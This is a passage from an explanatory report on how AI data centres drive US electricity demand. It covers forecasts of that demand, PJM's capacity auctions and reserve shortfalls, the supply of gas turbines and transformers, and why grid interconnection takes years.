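| IEA | 2026 | All data centres worldwide | Energy model, with allowance for bottlenecks | 950 TWh in 2030 |
| Smith and colleagues | June 2026 | All US data centres | Chip and server counts | 649 TWh in 2030 (range 521–843) |
| Ostrovsky | July 2026 | US AI | Trends | 100 GW in 2030 |

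These results are closer than they look. Smith and colleagues forecast 649 TWh a year, an average draw of 74 GW. They equate this to 148 GW of grid connections, because data centres use only about half of their connection capacity on average. The press can therefore report the same forecast as either 74 GW or 148 GW.

Anthropic's own evidence mixed up capacity and average power use. It cited Berkeley Lab for the claim that US data centres would "operate using" 74–132 GW in 2028. *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, 2025), a presentation of the same forecast, gives 325–580 TWh, an average of 37–66 GW. Assuming that data centres use 50% of their capacity gives the larger figures.

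The same conversion narrows the gap between forecasts for AI and forecasts for all data centres. In Smith and colleagues' main forecast, AI servers use 55% of the 649 TWh in 2030, an average of 41 GW, or about 46 GW with cooling and power losses. If they use half of their connected capacity on average, they would need about 93 GW of connections, close to Ostrovsky's 100 GW. For 2028, Smith and colleagues expect all data centres to use 464 TWh, which would require 106 GW of connections at the same rate of use. AI's share would be 53 GW if it took half, close to Anthropic's 50 GW. SemiAnalysis's 56 GW would be about 64 GW with cooling.

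This agreement is encouraging, but the forecasts are not fully independent. Anthropic's sources included SemiAnalysis, Berkeley Lab and its own expectation that a few companies would together need 20–25 GW for training and at least as much again for inference. Several of the forecasts also depend on the same few firms' estimates of chip sales.

Berkeley Lab and the IEA still disagree about US demand. Smith and colleagues project 649 TWh for the United States in 2030, and note that the IEA's 2025 report projected about 430 TWh, a third less. The IEA's 2026 update left its world forecast close to the earlier path, at 950 TWh. If that forecast and Berkeley Lab's US figure are both right, the American share would rise from just under half today to 68%, which is possible but would leave very little growth for other countries.

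Part of the difference probably comes from how each forecast treats shortages. The IEA expects tight supplies of chips, grid equipment and connections to hold back growth for some years, while Berkeley Lab doesn't model new limits of this kind. A low forecast may therefore reflect a shortage of power rather than a lack of demand for it. Citing the IEA's figure to show that AI's needs are modest and that the grid can easily meet them risks circular reasoning.

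If the IEA's US figure and Berkeley Lab's main forecast mark a plausible range, American data centres would draw about 50–75 GW on average in 2030, compared with 22 GW in 2024. AI would account for most of the increase. Data centres' share of US electricity is harder to predict because it also depends on how much other customers use. Smith and colleagues' 649 TWh would be 11.8% of national consumption if other customers use 24% more electricity by 2030, as NERC's forecasts imply. If other customers' use stayed flat, the share would be about 14%.

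National figures also don't show how concentrated the demand is. Blanford and colleagues expect data centres to use between 39% and 57% of Virginia's electricity by 2030. In their medium scenario, data centres use more than 20% of the electricity in seven other states, including Arizona, Iowa and Oregon.

### Why more efficient chips have not reduced demand

AI chips perform more calculations per unit of electricity every year. EPRI cites two estimates of the annual improvement, 26% for a sample of 47 processors sold from 2010 to 2023 and 40% for nine of the most widely used AI chips since 2019. The higher estimate rests on less data but may better represent the chips AI companies buy. Nvidia's B200, which followed the H100, draws 1,000 watts instead of 700 but is about 62% more efficient, a gain of 27% a year over the two years between them.

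At 40% a year, a fixed amount of computing needs 29% less electricity each year. Total demand falls only if the amount of computing grows by less than 40% a year, and it has grown far faster. For the largest AI models, EPRI expresses the relationship as

growth in power = growth in computing ÷ (growth in efficiency × growth in training time).

The computing that developers used to train these models grew about fourfold a year from 2018 to 2025. Power grew more slowly, because the computing done per unit of energy rose about 40% a year and training runs became about 26% longer each year, which spread the work over more days. The power needed for training therefore grew by a factor of about 4 ÷ (1.4 × 1.26) = 2.27 a year.

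Better software has saved even more electricity than better chips. EPRI cites an estimate that improved algorithms cut the computing needed to train a language model of a given quality by about two-thirds a year. If chips also improve by 40% a year, a developer could train about four times as many such models as the year before on the same electricity. The savings are larger still for everyday use, where IEA finds that energy per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year. Replacing every conventional internet search with a simple AI text query would take less than 4 TWh a year worldwide, under 1% of what data centres now use.

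But AI companies reported three times as many active users in 2025 as a year earlier, according to the IEA, and many users moved on to tasks that use more energy. Generating a video or running an agent, a program that carries out a task in many steps, can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text reply. Mytton (2026), in *AI data center energy in 2026*, explains that an agent can turn one request into many calls to a model, along with searches and checks on its own work. Each call may use little energy, but the agent can make the next one without waiting for the user to type a question.

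Companies' budgets also help to explain the pattern. A company that buys $10 billion of AI chips has largely determined its electricity needs, which depend on how many watts the chips draw per dollar spent. If next year's chips do more calculations per watt but draw as many watts per dollar, the same budget will buy more computing, but the chips will use just as much power. Budgets have been rising steeply. Five technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expects that to rise by another 75% in 2026.

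For much of the 2010s, according to Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid, data centres' electricity use rose only modestly even as computing grew, because equipment became more efficient and companies moved their computing into very large, well-run facilities. AI companies can't save much more by moving, since they already use such facilities. Smith and colleagues estimate that the average site for AI equipment uses only about 14% more electricity than the computing equipment inside it.

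AI's electricity use would therefore fall only if spending on computing slowed sharply. Users might find that cheaper models are good enough for most tasks, or developers might find that larger models no longer improve enough to justify their cost. Investors could also become less willing to wait for returns, a risk the IEA takes seriously because data-centre construction now relies heavily on borrowed and outside money. If budgets stayed flat, a few more years of efficiency gains could let companies do more work with less power.

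If power were the main limit on AI, however, more efficient chips would ease the effects of a power shortage without reducing demand for electricity. A company with money to spend but only 1 GW of electricity would use them to get more computing from that gigawatt, and would still use all of it. EPRI similarly argues that, in training, a breakthrough in efficiency could speed up the growth of computing without reducing demand for power.

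### The failed forecast of 1999

People have overestimated how much electricity computers would need before. In 1999 the US coal industry claimed that information technology would need half of the country's electricity by 2020, and that a strong economy therefore required many more coal plants. Lovins (2025) recalls in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* that senior officials believed this and that companies built hundreds of power plants nobody needed. In 2018 data centres used about 2% of US electricity. Home computers, phones and networks added to this, but the total was still far below half.

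The gas boom of 2001–2005 shows that overbuilding did happen, but the forecast was probably only one cause, because investors in the newly opened wholesale markets had other reasons to expect a profit.

Lovins, a long-standing advocate of energy efficiency, thinks the country is repeating the mistake and could waste hundreds of billions of dollars. He points out that future demand is the product of several uncertain quantities, including how many people will pay for AI and how much electricity each task will take, so errors in estimating them multiply. In May 2025 he also argued that AI's effect on national electricity use was barely visible, since data centres' share had risen only from 4.4% to 4.5% in 2024.

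Later figures have weakened that last argument. Berkeley Lab now puts the 2024 share at 4.7%, and data centres' consumption grew by about 22% in 2025. The forecasts are also less extreme than the one from 1999. EPRI's high scenario gives data centres 17% of US electricity in 2030. The coal industry was guessing about demand 21 years ahead, whereas much of the growth in EPRI's scenario would come from buildings already under construction and chips already ordered.

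Recent forecasts have also been too low. According to Anthropic, the equipment maker Schneider Electric predicted in 2023 that AI data centres worldwide would need 14–19 GW by 2028. Epoch AI estimates that the world had passed that level by the end of 2025.

Lovins's warning applies most strongly to the years around and after 2030. Smith considers forecasts reasonably well founded for the first three or four years, when they can draw on chip orders and construction in progress, but much more speculative after that. New gas turbines take five to seven years to arrive, according to Crosier and colleagues. A utility that orders one today therefore has to commit its money based on forecasts for the more speculative period.

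## Can enough power plants be built to cover peak demand?

No power system can rule out every shortage, so planners choose an acceptable risk and calculate how much capacity they need to stay within it. American grid operators generally aim for a shortage of generation on no more than one day in ten years. This standard excludes outages caused by fallen lines and storm damage. Those outages account for most of the power cuts that households notice, and more power plants would not prevent them.

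PJM's region includes northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, and PJM publishes its calculations in unusual detail. Rocha-Garrido (2026), in *Installed Reserve Margin (IRM), Forecast Pool Requirement (FPR)*, sets them out for the year from June 2029. PJM's planners begin with the plants they expect to have, which total 203.0 GW after a first discount for wind and solar farms. They simulate these plants using weather records since 1993 and plants' actual performance since 2012, and raise or lower demand until the simulation produces shortages on 0.1 days a year. That happens at a peak of 166.5 GW, which the plants' total capacity exceeds by 21.9%. After PJM subtracts 1.5 points for help from neighbouring grids, the required reserve margin is 20.4%.

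The planners then convert the margin into accredited capacity. The average accreditation across the fleet is 76.68%, so

accredited capacity needed = expected peak × 1.204 × 0.7668 = expected peak × 0.923.

PJM's *2029/2030 RPM Base Residual Auction Planning Period Parameters* (2026) gives an expected peak of 171.9 GW, which makes the requirement 158.7 GW of accredited capacity. The requirement can be lower than the peak because accredited capacity measures what plants contribute in the worst hours of the simulation. Most of those hours fall in severe cold, when many gas plants fail together and demand is usually below its summer peak. On a hot afternoon, the same fleet can deliver much more than its accredited total.

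A grid that only just meets the standard is still very reliable. In PJM's two latest simulations, supply falls short for a little over 20 minutes a year on average, leaving about 2,000 MWh of demand unmet, as much as a 1 GW data centre uses in two hours.

### Covering 1 GW of new data centres

If developers in PJM open data centres that draw a constant 1 GW, the region needs another 0.923 GW of accredited capacity under PJM's formula. The third column of the table shows that figure divided by the percentages in PJM's *ELCC Class Ratings for the 2029/2030 Base Residual Auction*.

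| Type of plant | PJM percentage | Nameplate needed under PJM's formula (GW) | Nameplate needed to keep the risk unchanged (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 96% | 0.96 | 1.04 |
| Coal | 84% | 1.10 | 1.19 |
| Gas, combined cycle | 75% | 1.23 | 1.33 |
| Gas, simple turbine without backup fuel | 59% | 1.56 | 1.69 |
| Four-hour batteries | 57% | 1.62 | 1.75 |
| Onshore wind | 37% | 2.50 | 2.70 |
| Solar that tracks the sun | 7% | 13.2 | 14.3 |

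The last column is higher because PJM's formula treats new demand like average demand, whereas a data centre draws about as much power on a freezing January night as on a July afternoon. PJM rates plants against a hypothetical plant that never fails, which would be rated 100%, and 1 GW of such a plant would exactly offset 1 GW of constant load. Keeping shortages as rare as before therefore requires 1 GW of accredited capacity for each 1 GW of constant load, about 8% more than the formula requires.

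Nobody would build 13 GW of solar farms to serve 1 GW of data centres, because at a capacity factor of 25% they would generate more than three times the electricity the data centres use in a year. Batteries can cover the tightest hours but generate no electricity. A much better option is to combine 4 GW of solar, which would generate about as much in a year as the data centres consume and earn 0.28 GW of accreditation, with 1.1 GW of four-hour batteries, which would supply the rest of the accreditation needed. The data centres would still rely on other plants on most winter nights.

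This mixture also gets worse with time. PJM's *Preliminary ELCC Class Ratings for Period 2028/2029 through 2042/2043* (2026) shows the percentage for four-hour batteries falling from 57% in 2029/30 to 42% a year later, 30% in 2032/33 and 19% in 2042/43. It explains that in a cold spell lasting several days, batteries run down on the first day and cannot recharge overnight if demand stays high, so they start the second day empty. Adding more batteries doesn't help much, because they also need spare electricity to charge. By 2032/33 the developer in the example would need 2.1 GW of batteries beside the same solar farms.

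PJM calls these later percentages indicative, and they depend on a consultant's forecast of which plants will open and close. Even the near-term rating for simple gas turbines without backup fuel fell from 67% to 59% between one auction and the next, mostly because more of the risk in the simulation fell in winter. Rocha-Garrido attributes the shift towards winter partly to data centres, which are growing so fast that they draw more power in January than they did the summer before.

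### How PJM buys capacity

Utilities in much of PJM's territory no longer own the plants that supply their customers. PJM therefore holds an auction in which plant owners promise to be available in a future year, running from June to May. They earn this money on top of what they get for the electricity they sell. The auction works as follows:

1. PJM forecasts peak demand for the year, using utilities' reports of the data centres they expect.
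2. It multiplies the forecast by the factor above to get the accredited capacity it needs, and subtracts the share of utilities that arrange their own supply.
3. It draws a demand curve, which sets a high price if capacity is scarce and a lower one if there is plenty. The curve depends partly on the cost of building a new plant, minus the profit that plant could expect from selling electricity.
4. Owners offer their accredited capacity at a price. Most existing plants must take part, and PJM limits what they may ask if too few companies are competing.
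5. PJM accepts the cheapest offers first, until supply meets the demand curve. Everyone whose offer it accepts gets the same price, except that the price can be higher in areas with too few lines to import what they need.

Prices are in dollars per megawatt of accredited capacity per day. At $325, a 1 GW combined-cycle plant accredited at 78% of its capacity earns about $93 million a year for being available.

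PJM normally holds each auction three years ahead, but a dispute over its rules led FERC to order delays, and the auctions have not returned to that schedule. In a statement published by FERC (2026), a commissioner described PJM as in "a constant state of triage" ever since. The July 2026 auction took place only 23 months before the year it covered. With such short notice, high prices can keep an old plant open or bring in a battery, but there isn't enough time to build a gas plant from scratch.

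### Two shortfalls in a row

The figures below come from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). The capacity column leaves out utilities that supply themselves, but the reserve margins include them.

| Year covered | Auction held | Price per MW-day | Accredited capacity bought (MW) | Reserve margin | Target | Shortfall (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | July 2024 | $269.92 | 135,684 | 18.5% | 17.8% | None overall |
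| 2026/27 | July 2025 | $329.17 | 134,205 | 18.9% | 18.6% | None overall |
| 2027/28 | December 2025 | $333.44 | 134,478 | 14.9% | 20.0% | 6,517 |
| 2028/29 | July 2026 | $325.00 | 138,318 | 14.7% | 20.0% | 6,831 |

The price for 2024/25 had been $28.92, so it rose more than ninefold in a single auction. T&D World's *PJM Interconnection’s Capacity Auction Secures Resources to Meet RTO Reliability Requirement* (2024) attributed the jump to plant closures, higher demand and new market rules. Those rules included stricter accreditation, which makes the capacity figures hard to compare with those of earlier years. Two zones fell short in that auction, although PJM as a whole did not.

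PJM (2026) explained that during a shortfall it might still serve everyone, but would have to run the system with smaller reserves and more risk. The 14.7% margin is above what most engineers would call an emergency, but 5.3 points below what the one-in-ten standard requires.

PJM bought 138,318 MW of capacity in its July 2026 auction, about 3,800 MW more than in December. New plants and upgrades to existing ones contributed only 525 MW of the increase. Most of the rest came from higher accreditation percentages and from plants that had not taken part in the previous auction. The forecast peak rose by 1,375 MW, mainly because of large loads, so new plants and upgrades covered about 40% of one year's growth in forecast peak demand.

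Since the 2026/27 auction, PJM has also capped prices under an agreement with the region's governors, and FERC has extended the cap to 2029/30. According to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Accepts PJM Capacity Market Price Collar Extension* (2026), PJM argued that prices under the cap would still signal the need for existing plants while protecting customers. The cap had little immediate effect on the shortfall. When PJM reran the July auction without it, the price was $554.72 in most of the region, but PJM bought only 77 MW more. Even if PJM had accepted every offer at any price, it would have been about 5.6 GW short.

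The rerun can't show what developers would have offered if they had expected high prices to last. PJM acknowledges that a cap can reduce investment. A gas plant runs for thirty years or more, and its investors have to guess what politicians will allow it to earn after the first few years. Julia Hoos of the consultancy Aurora Energy argued that the system brings in neither new plants nor customers willing to cut back, and warned of an "intervention doom loop" (Howland, 2026, *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows*). She may be right, but the two failed auctions are weak evidence for this, because with so little notice it would have been hard to attract large plants even without a cap.

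PJM scheduled its next auction, which covers 2029/30, for December 2026, with a price cap of $337.83. That auction will probably fall short as well. By Rocha-Garrido's figures, the expected fleet is 2.7 GW below the requirement even if every plant takes part. The same comparison for the July auction showed a gap of 1.4 GW, and the actual shortfall was almost five times as large.

### The backstop auction

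PJM's rules require a "backstop" auction after three consecutive auctions miss the reserve target by more than one percentage point, but PJM decided to act after two. In January 2026, the White House and the governors of PJM's 13 states called for new contracts to support power plants, and PJM's board made similar plans. In the spring, FERC's chair suggested that PJM might be "too big to function", and the board sped up its timetable, according to Utility Dive.

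Both buyers and sellers showed interest when PJM asked for information in the spring, with 119 organisations sending 456 responses (PJM, 2026). Of these organisations, 21 had a total of 47 large-load projects averaging about 850 MW each. Together the projects would use roughly 40 GW, nearly a quarter of PJM's peak demand, but the responses don't commit anyone to build.

On 31 July PJM filed its plan with FERC to buy the 6,831 MW missing from the July auction under contracts of up to 15 years, instead of the one year a normal auction covers (American Public Power Association, 2026). The average price could be as high as $555 per megawatt-day, almost exactly what the July auction would have produced without a cap. At that price, all 6,831 MW would cost about $1.4 billion a year. Bidding was due to open on 30 September.

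The day before, FERC accepted the plan but suspended it for five months and ordered a written hearing on how to divide the cost, what collateral buyers must post and what companies owe if they leave PJM. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Accepts and Suspends PJM’s Reliability Backstop Procurement Proposal* notes that FERC encouraged PJM to avoid the hearing by filing a better version. Howland (2026), in *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*, reported the chair's criticism of PJM.

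PJM filed its amended reliability backstop proposal on 29 October. Bidding would run from 1 to 28 March 2027, PJM would set the final amount of capacity on 28 April, and results would follow on 10 May (PJM Inside Lines, *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal*, 2026). PJM would subtract from that amount any capacity that data-centre companies had already bought directly from new plants. The proposal still needs FERC's approval.

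Even on this schedule, winners would have about a year before the shortfall begins in June 2028. Batteries, upgrades and plants already under construction could be ready by then, but a developer that had not yet ordered a gas turbine could not finish a gas plant in time.

PJM might also need to buy very little, as little as 630 MW, because utilities had lowered their forecasts of large loads, analysts at the investment bank Jefferies said in early November, according to *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026). In that case, more than 90% of the shortfall would have disappeared within four months.

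### How uncertain data centres affect the forecasts

PJM's shortfall is the difference between two large numbers, so a small change in the demand forecast can eliminate it. The 6,831 MW shortfall corresponds to 7.3 GW of peak demand, or 4.4% of the forecast. If PJM overestimated demand by that much, it had no shortfall.

PJM has no queue of its own for data centres and relies on what utilities report. It discounts projects that look unlikely, but cannot easily tell whether two utilities are reporting the same project. *PJM Kicks Off Annual Process of Vetting Large Load Requests* (PJM Inside Lines, 2026) describes new guidelines for judging which projects will go ahead. Twelve utilities presented their numbers under these guidelines in September.

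In January of that year, PJM had already lowered its forecast peak for summer 2027 from about 164 GW to 160 GW, as reported in Energy Connects' *Key US Power Grid Cuts Demand Outlook on Overstated AI Boom*. PJM had used the older forecast in its December 2025 auction. With the newer one, the auction's shortfall would have been closer to 3 GW than 6.5 GW. Jefferies read the January cut as a sign of delay rather than weak demand, according to Utility Dive. The July auction supports that reading, since PJM's forecast for 2028/29 was again about 166 GW.

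PJM will hold its December auction before it finishes its new forecast in about February. In August, the Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2026, *Base Residual Auction for 2029/2030*) asked PJM to prevent excessive prices, citing the stricter vetting and growing local resistance to data centres. In November, PJM's independent market monitor and several states' consumer advocates asked PJM to delay the auction until it had removed data centres from the forecast (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*). A lower forecast would mostly affect the price, because PJM has been accepting nearly all the capacity on offer.

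However, falling forecasts do not prove that power is plentiful, because some developers may have dropped their projects when they could not get any.

Forecasts for Texas are even less certain. In 2025 ERCOT's utilities reported enough expected load to raise peak demand from 85.5 GW in August 2023 to 218 GW by 2031. ERCOT then assumed that projects would arrive late and that data centres would use only about half of what they had requested, which lowered the forecast to about 145 GW. The 73 GW difference is more than ten times PJM's shortfall. ERCOT also has no capacity auction, so a Texas developer must judge the forecasts for itself and builds a plant only if it expects to earn enough from selling power.

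In its latest ten-year assessment, published in 2025, NERC combines forecasts from across the continent and expects summer peak demand to rise by over 224 GW, up from 132 GW in the previous year's edition. Households and ordinary businesses don't change their plans that fast, so most of the 92 GW revision must come from data centres and other large loads. NERC accepts much of the demand growth that utilities report, but when it judges the risk of shortages, it relies mainly on new plants that are well advanced. This is a sensible way to find places that could face shortages, but it probably overstates how many will.

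The Department of Energy's *Emergency Order No. 202-26-23* cites NERC's finding that PJM is at high risk of shortfalls over the next five years. DiGangi (2026), in *PJM faces 2030 reliability crisis if data center load growth continues*, reports on a September 2026 study led by Synapse for the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission. In the study's worst case, PJM runs short on more than 13 days a year, over 100 times the standard. PJM and its utilities would be unlikely to keep connecting customers if there were blackouts every month. The result is therefore better evidence that some of the projected data centres will have to wait, or cut back at peak, than that Pennsylvania will have 13 days of blackouts a year.

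### What developers can build by 2030

Most utilities would choose gas plants to meet steady demand, and the main obstacle to building them is the supply of turbines. Three companies, GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, make most of the world's large gas turbines. GE Vernova told investors in December 2025 that it expected to end the year with orders and reservations for about 80 GW. It planned to produce about 20 GW a year by mid-2026 and 24 GW by 2028, so it had a backlog of about four years of output. Mitsubishi planned to double its capacity, and Siemens Energy announced a $1 billion expansion in the United States.

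Turbine manufacturers could expand faster if they were sure the orders would last, but orders collapsed after the gas boom of 2001–2005 and left them with factories they didn't need. The few specialised foundries that make the hottest parts of a turbine would also have to expand. Crosier and colleagues report a wait of five to seven years, so a company that orders a turbine now will probably get it after 2030. Most of the gas capacity that opens by 2030 will therefore belong to companies that have already reserved their equipment.

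If half of GE Vernova's planned 24 GW of turbines a year went to American plants with a 75% rating, they would add 9 GW of accredited capacity annually. But some turbines will replace old plants, and others will go to data centres' own sites.

Solar farms and batteries are much quicker to build, and factories can supply plenty of panels and batteries. The obstacles are grid connections, local permits and, increasingly, federal policy. A July 2025 law ended the main tax credits for wind and solar projects that start construction after 4 July 2026, unless they are running by the end of 2027. Developers rushed to start projects before the deadline, which should support construction for several years but may leave a gap afterwards. Batteries kept their credits, with restrictions on Chinese parts.

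Keeping old coal plants open is the fastest option. A gigawatt of coal has the same accredited capacity in PJM as 12 GW of solar. Since May 2025 the Department of Energy has used emergency orders, each lasting up to 90 days, to stop several ageing plants from closing. In PJM, some owners have also withdrawn their plans to close, which helped enlarge the fleet that Rocha-Garrido expects for 2029/30. Yet the coal capacity on offer in PJM fell by 3.5 GW between the last two auctions, nearly seven times the new capacity that PJM bought, although some of those plants switched to gas rather than closing. Delaying closures cannot meet growth for long, and old plants become less dependable as they age.

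Nuclear power has the best rating but can add little by 2030. Owners are working to restart three closed reactors with a total capacity of about 2.2 GW: Palisades in Michigan, Duane Arnold in Iowa and the undamaged unit at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Few other closed reactors are in good enough condition to restart. The last two large reactors built in the United States, at Vogtle in Georgia, began operating in 2023 and 2024, seven years late and at more than twice the original budget. A few small reactors of new designs may start around 2030, but together they would add hundreds of megawatts at most.

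### Comparing construction with growth in demand

In early 2026, developers told EIA they planned to add about 86 GW of capacity during the year. The next table applies PJM's percentages to the main types, assuming all batteries last four hours and all gas plants are combined-cycle.

| Type | Planned for 2026 (GW) | PJM percentage | Accredited (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 43.4 | 7% | 3.0 |
| Batteries | 24.0 | 57% | 13.7 |
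| Wind | 11.8 | 37% | 4.4 |
| Natural gas | 6.3 | 75% | 4.7 |
| Total | 85.5 | – | 25.8 |

Developers usually add less capacity than they plan. In 2025 they expected to add 63 GW and added 53 GW, not counting closures. In the first four months of 2026, total US capacity rose by about 18 GW. If developers complete the same share of their plans as in 2025, they will add nearly 22 GW of accredited capacity in 2026.

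NERC's forecast implies that summer peaks will grow by about 22 GW a year, which would take roughly 21 GW of accredited capacity under PJM's formula. In the medium and high scenarios of Blanford and colleagues, data centres alone add between 8 and 12 GW of peak load a year to 2030. If the United States were a single grid, the current pace of construction would add slightly more capacity than NERC's forecast requires, and much more than data centres alone would need.

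There are three reasons to be less optimistic. First, plant closures reduce the total. Second, batteries make up more than half of it, and they would count for about half as much under PJM's percentages for 2032/33. Third, developers build most solar farms and batteries in places like Texas, California and Arizona, where they can't help meet demand on a cold night in Virginia without new long-distance lines.

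The comparison looks much worse in PJM. The PJM annual report for 2025 projected that data centres would add up to about 30 GW of demand between 2025 and 2030, which would require almost 28 GW of accredited capacity. Adding that much capacity at 525 MW per auction would take more than fifty auctions. The pace will improve as new gas plants and batteries arrive, but in Rocha-Garrido's figures accredited capacity grows by only 1.4 GW from 2028/29 to 2029/30, while the expected peak grows by 6 GW.

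Where plants are built within PJM also matters. According to the planning documents for the December auction, northern Illinois and Dominion's zone in Virginia cannot import enough power to meet their needs in some emergencies. The import limit for northern Illinois fell by 68% in one year, partly because of new data centres. New plants in Ohio or Pennsylvania would help PJM reach its overall target, but they could not fully protect these two areas, where data centres are straining the grid most, until utilities build more transmission lines.

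## Why does connecting a data centre to the grid take years?

A developer can usually build a data centre in about two years, but in much of the country getting power to it takes longer. Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh expects 50–60% of data-centre projects to miss the one- to two-year schedules companies hope for (Osmonbekov, 2026, *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up*). Connecting a large load or a power plant to the grid, known as interconnection, requires studies, approvals and construction. Regulators have concentrated on speeding up the studies, but building the substations and lines takes most of the time.

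### From request to first power

Suppose a developer wants 500 MW for a new campus a few miles from a high-voltage line. The times below are rough because every utility has its own procedure, and some steps overlap.

| Step | Rough time | Common causes of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Application | 1–3 months | Missing land rights, deposits or technical details |
| Load study | 3–12 months | Earlier requests, and repeat studies when other projects drop out |
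| Contract | 3–12 months | Disputes over collateral and the cost of upgrades |
| Transformers and circuit breakers | 2–3 years | Manufacturers' full order books |
| New substation and short line | 1–3 years | Permits, land, and limits on when crews can switch off existing lines |
| Upgrades to the wider network | 3–10 years | Route approval and disputes between states |
| Testing and energising | 1–3 months | Failed tests and wrong protection settings |

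In the application, the developer states how much power it wants and how quickly its demand will rise. The utility's engineers then add the data centre to a computer model of the grid as they expect it to look in the year the data centre opens. They check that no line overheats and that voltages stay within limits, first with everything working and then with each important line, transformer or power plant out of service in turn. A network that can easily carry another 500 MW when everything is working may fail this test when one line is out of service.

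These studies take about nine months in some regions that have a dedicated process for large loads, and longer when requests pile up, according to *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise or justify interconnection rules*, a summary by the law firm White & Case. They produce a list of upgrades, such as a new substation, another transformer at an existing one, and heavier wires on a line 30 miles away. Foley's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM* explains that a large data centre taking full service in PJM would probably have to wait for every upgrade it needs. It therefore can't open until the slowest upgrade is finished, unless it accepts a connection that the operator can interrupt.

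If the study takes nine months, the contract six, equipment and construction three years, and testing three months, the campus gets power after four and a half years. Cutting the study to three months would save only half a year. If the wait for equipment determines how long construction takes, the utility could save up to 15 months by ordering transformers on the day it received the application. Most utilities won't do that without a contract, because other customers might have to pay for the equipment if the developer cancelled the project. Some large developers therefore buy their own transformers before they know exactly where they will use them.

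### The wait for transformers

Manufacturers build most large power transformers to the buyer's specification. In mid-2025 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average American wait at 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for the type that raises the voltage at a power plant. Before the pandemic, waits of a year or less were common. High-voltage circuit breakers, which cut off a faulty line, can also take two to three years. The lower-voltage switchgear inside a data centre is quicker to get, but often takes around a year.

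Transformer factories can't expand quickly because winding is skilled manual work and the cores need a special electrical steel that only one American company makes. Most large transformers come from abroad, so tariffs raise their price. Data centres also compete for transformers with the power plants that would supply their electricity, since each new solar farm or gas plant needs its own. Utilities also need transformers to replace old ones, many of which date from the construction boom of the 1960s and 1970s.

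### Why power plants wait even longer

Gillett (2026), in *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*, reports that the median power plant waited less than 20 months for interconnection in 2005 and 55 months in 2023. Osmonbekov cites a newer Berkeley Lab finding that plants that came online in 2025 had taken a median of five years.

Berkeley Lab measures the time from a plant's connection request to its first day of commercial operation. The five-year figure therefore includes the months a developer spends finding a buyer for the electricity, raising money, getting local permits and building the plant, but it excludes withdrawn projects. It is also slow to reflect reforms, because the request for the median plant that opened in 2025 dates from around 2020, under rules that many grid operators have since replaced.

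A power plant goes through much the same steps to connect as a data centre. Its developer applies to the grid operator, which studies how the plant's output would change the flows on surrounding lines and assigns it a share of any upgrades. The developer then signs an agreement, orders equipment and builds. PJM expects its studies to take about two years, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half* (2026). PJM has complained for years that developers have not built tens of gigawatts of plants that passed its studies, often for lack of financing, permits or equipment. Faster studies alone would not get those plants built.

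### How one project delays another

A study of one project has to make assumptions about other projects that want to use the same equipment. Suppose a substation has 400 MW of spare capacity. Data centres A and B each ask for 300 MW, and then C asks for 200 MW. The substation has enough capacity for A but not for B as well, so the utility tells B to pay $60 million for a transformer that adds 400 MW, which leaves just enough capacity for C.

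If B then drops out, nobody is paying for the transformer, and A and C together exceed the original limit by 100 MW. The utility has to study C again and ask it for the $60 million. If C decides that is too much and leaves as well, the next applicant also needs a new study. Real networks have hundreds of lines and transformers that could overload, so a withdrawal can affect projects in another state.

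Gillett blames first-come, first-served queues, in which a valuable project can get stuck behind a doubtful one. This fairly describes how most recently opened plants got their connections. But in 2023 FERC told grid operators to study plants in groups and charge higher deposits, and PJM now calls its approach "first-ready, first-served". Projects in a group share the cost of an upgrade, so no single applicant has to pay for a whole transformer because it applied at the wrong moment. Projects still depend on each other, though, because if a large one withdraws, the others' shares of the cost change.

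Speculative requests make the delay much worse. A place in the queue is valuable when power is scarce, and for a long time it cost little to hold one. Longer waits give developers more reason to apply in several places for a single campus. By Berkeley Lab's count, only about 13% of the generating capacity that entered American queues between 2000 and 2019 had started operating by the end of 2024.

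AEP Ohio, a utility that serves the data centre cluster around Columbus, stopped signing agreements with new data centres in 2023, when it faced more than 30 GW of requests. Ohio regulators then let it charge large data centres for at least 85% of the power they had reserved, even if they used less. Requests fell to about 13 GW. Some developers who left may have had real projects they could no longer finance, but most of the missing 17 GW would probably never have been built.

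Texas's large-load queue is far longer, at 438 GW according to a headline in Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid*. That is about five times the highest demand the state's grid has ever met.

### Northern Virginia and Texas

CSIS reported in early 2025 that data centres in northern Virginia face waits of up to seven years to connect to the grid. Dominion, the local utility, had given this as the upper end for sites that need more than 100 MW. The region's main problem is a shortage of transmission capacity. In 2022 Dominion told developers in eastern Loudoun County that it couldn't connect some finished buildings on time because the transmission lines into the area were nearly full.

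In Santa Clara, California, two newly completed data centres stood empty in late 2025, and the city's utility did not expect to finish the necessary upgrades until 2028. In Ohio, requests have grown faster than the local system. FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) cites a forecast by the utility AES Ohio that new load will nearly triple its peak demand by 2032.

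Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in much of the Great Plains, offers a 90-day study to large loads that come with designated generating capacity, according to White & Case. The study is quick partly because a power plant close to its customer puts less strain on the rest of the network. This process shortens only the study, so developers still have to wait for transformers.

Texas is the usual example of a faster system. Under ERCOT's "connect and manage" method, the owner of a new power plant pays for the equipment that joins it to the grid and does not have to wait for upgrades farther away. If the lines reach capacity, ERCOT orders plants to reduce their output. The owner therefore risks losing sales, while Texas customers pay for most of the transmission that ERCOT adds later. CSIS credits this method, along with plentiful land and easy permitting, for the state's lead in building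 new plants.

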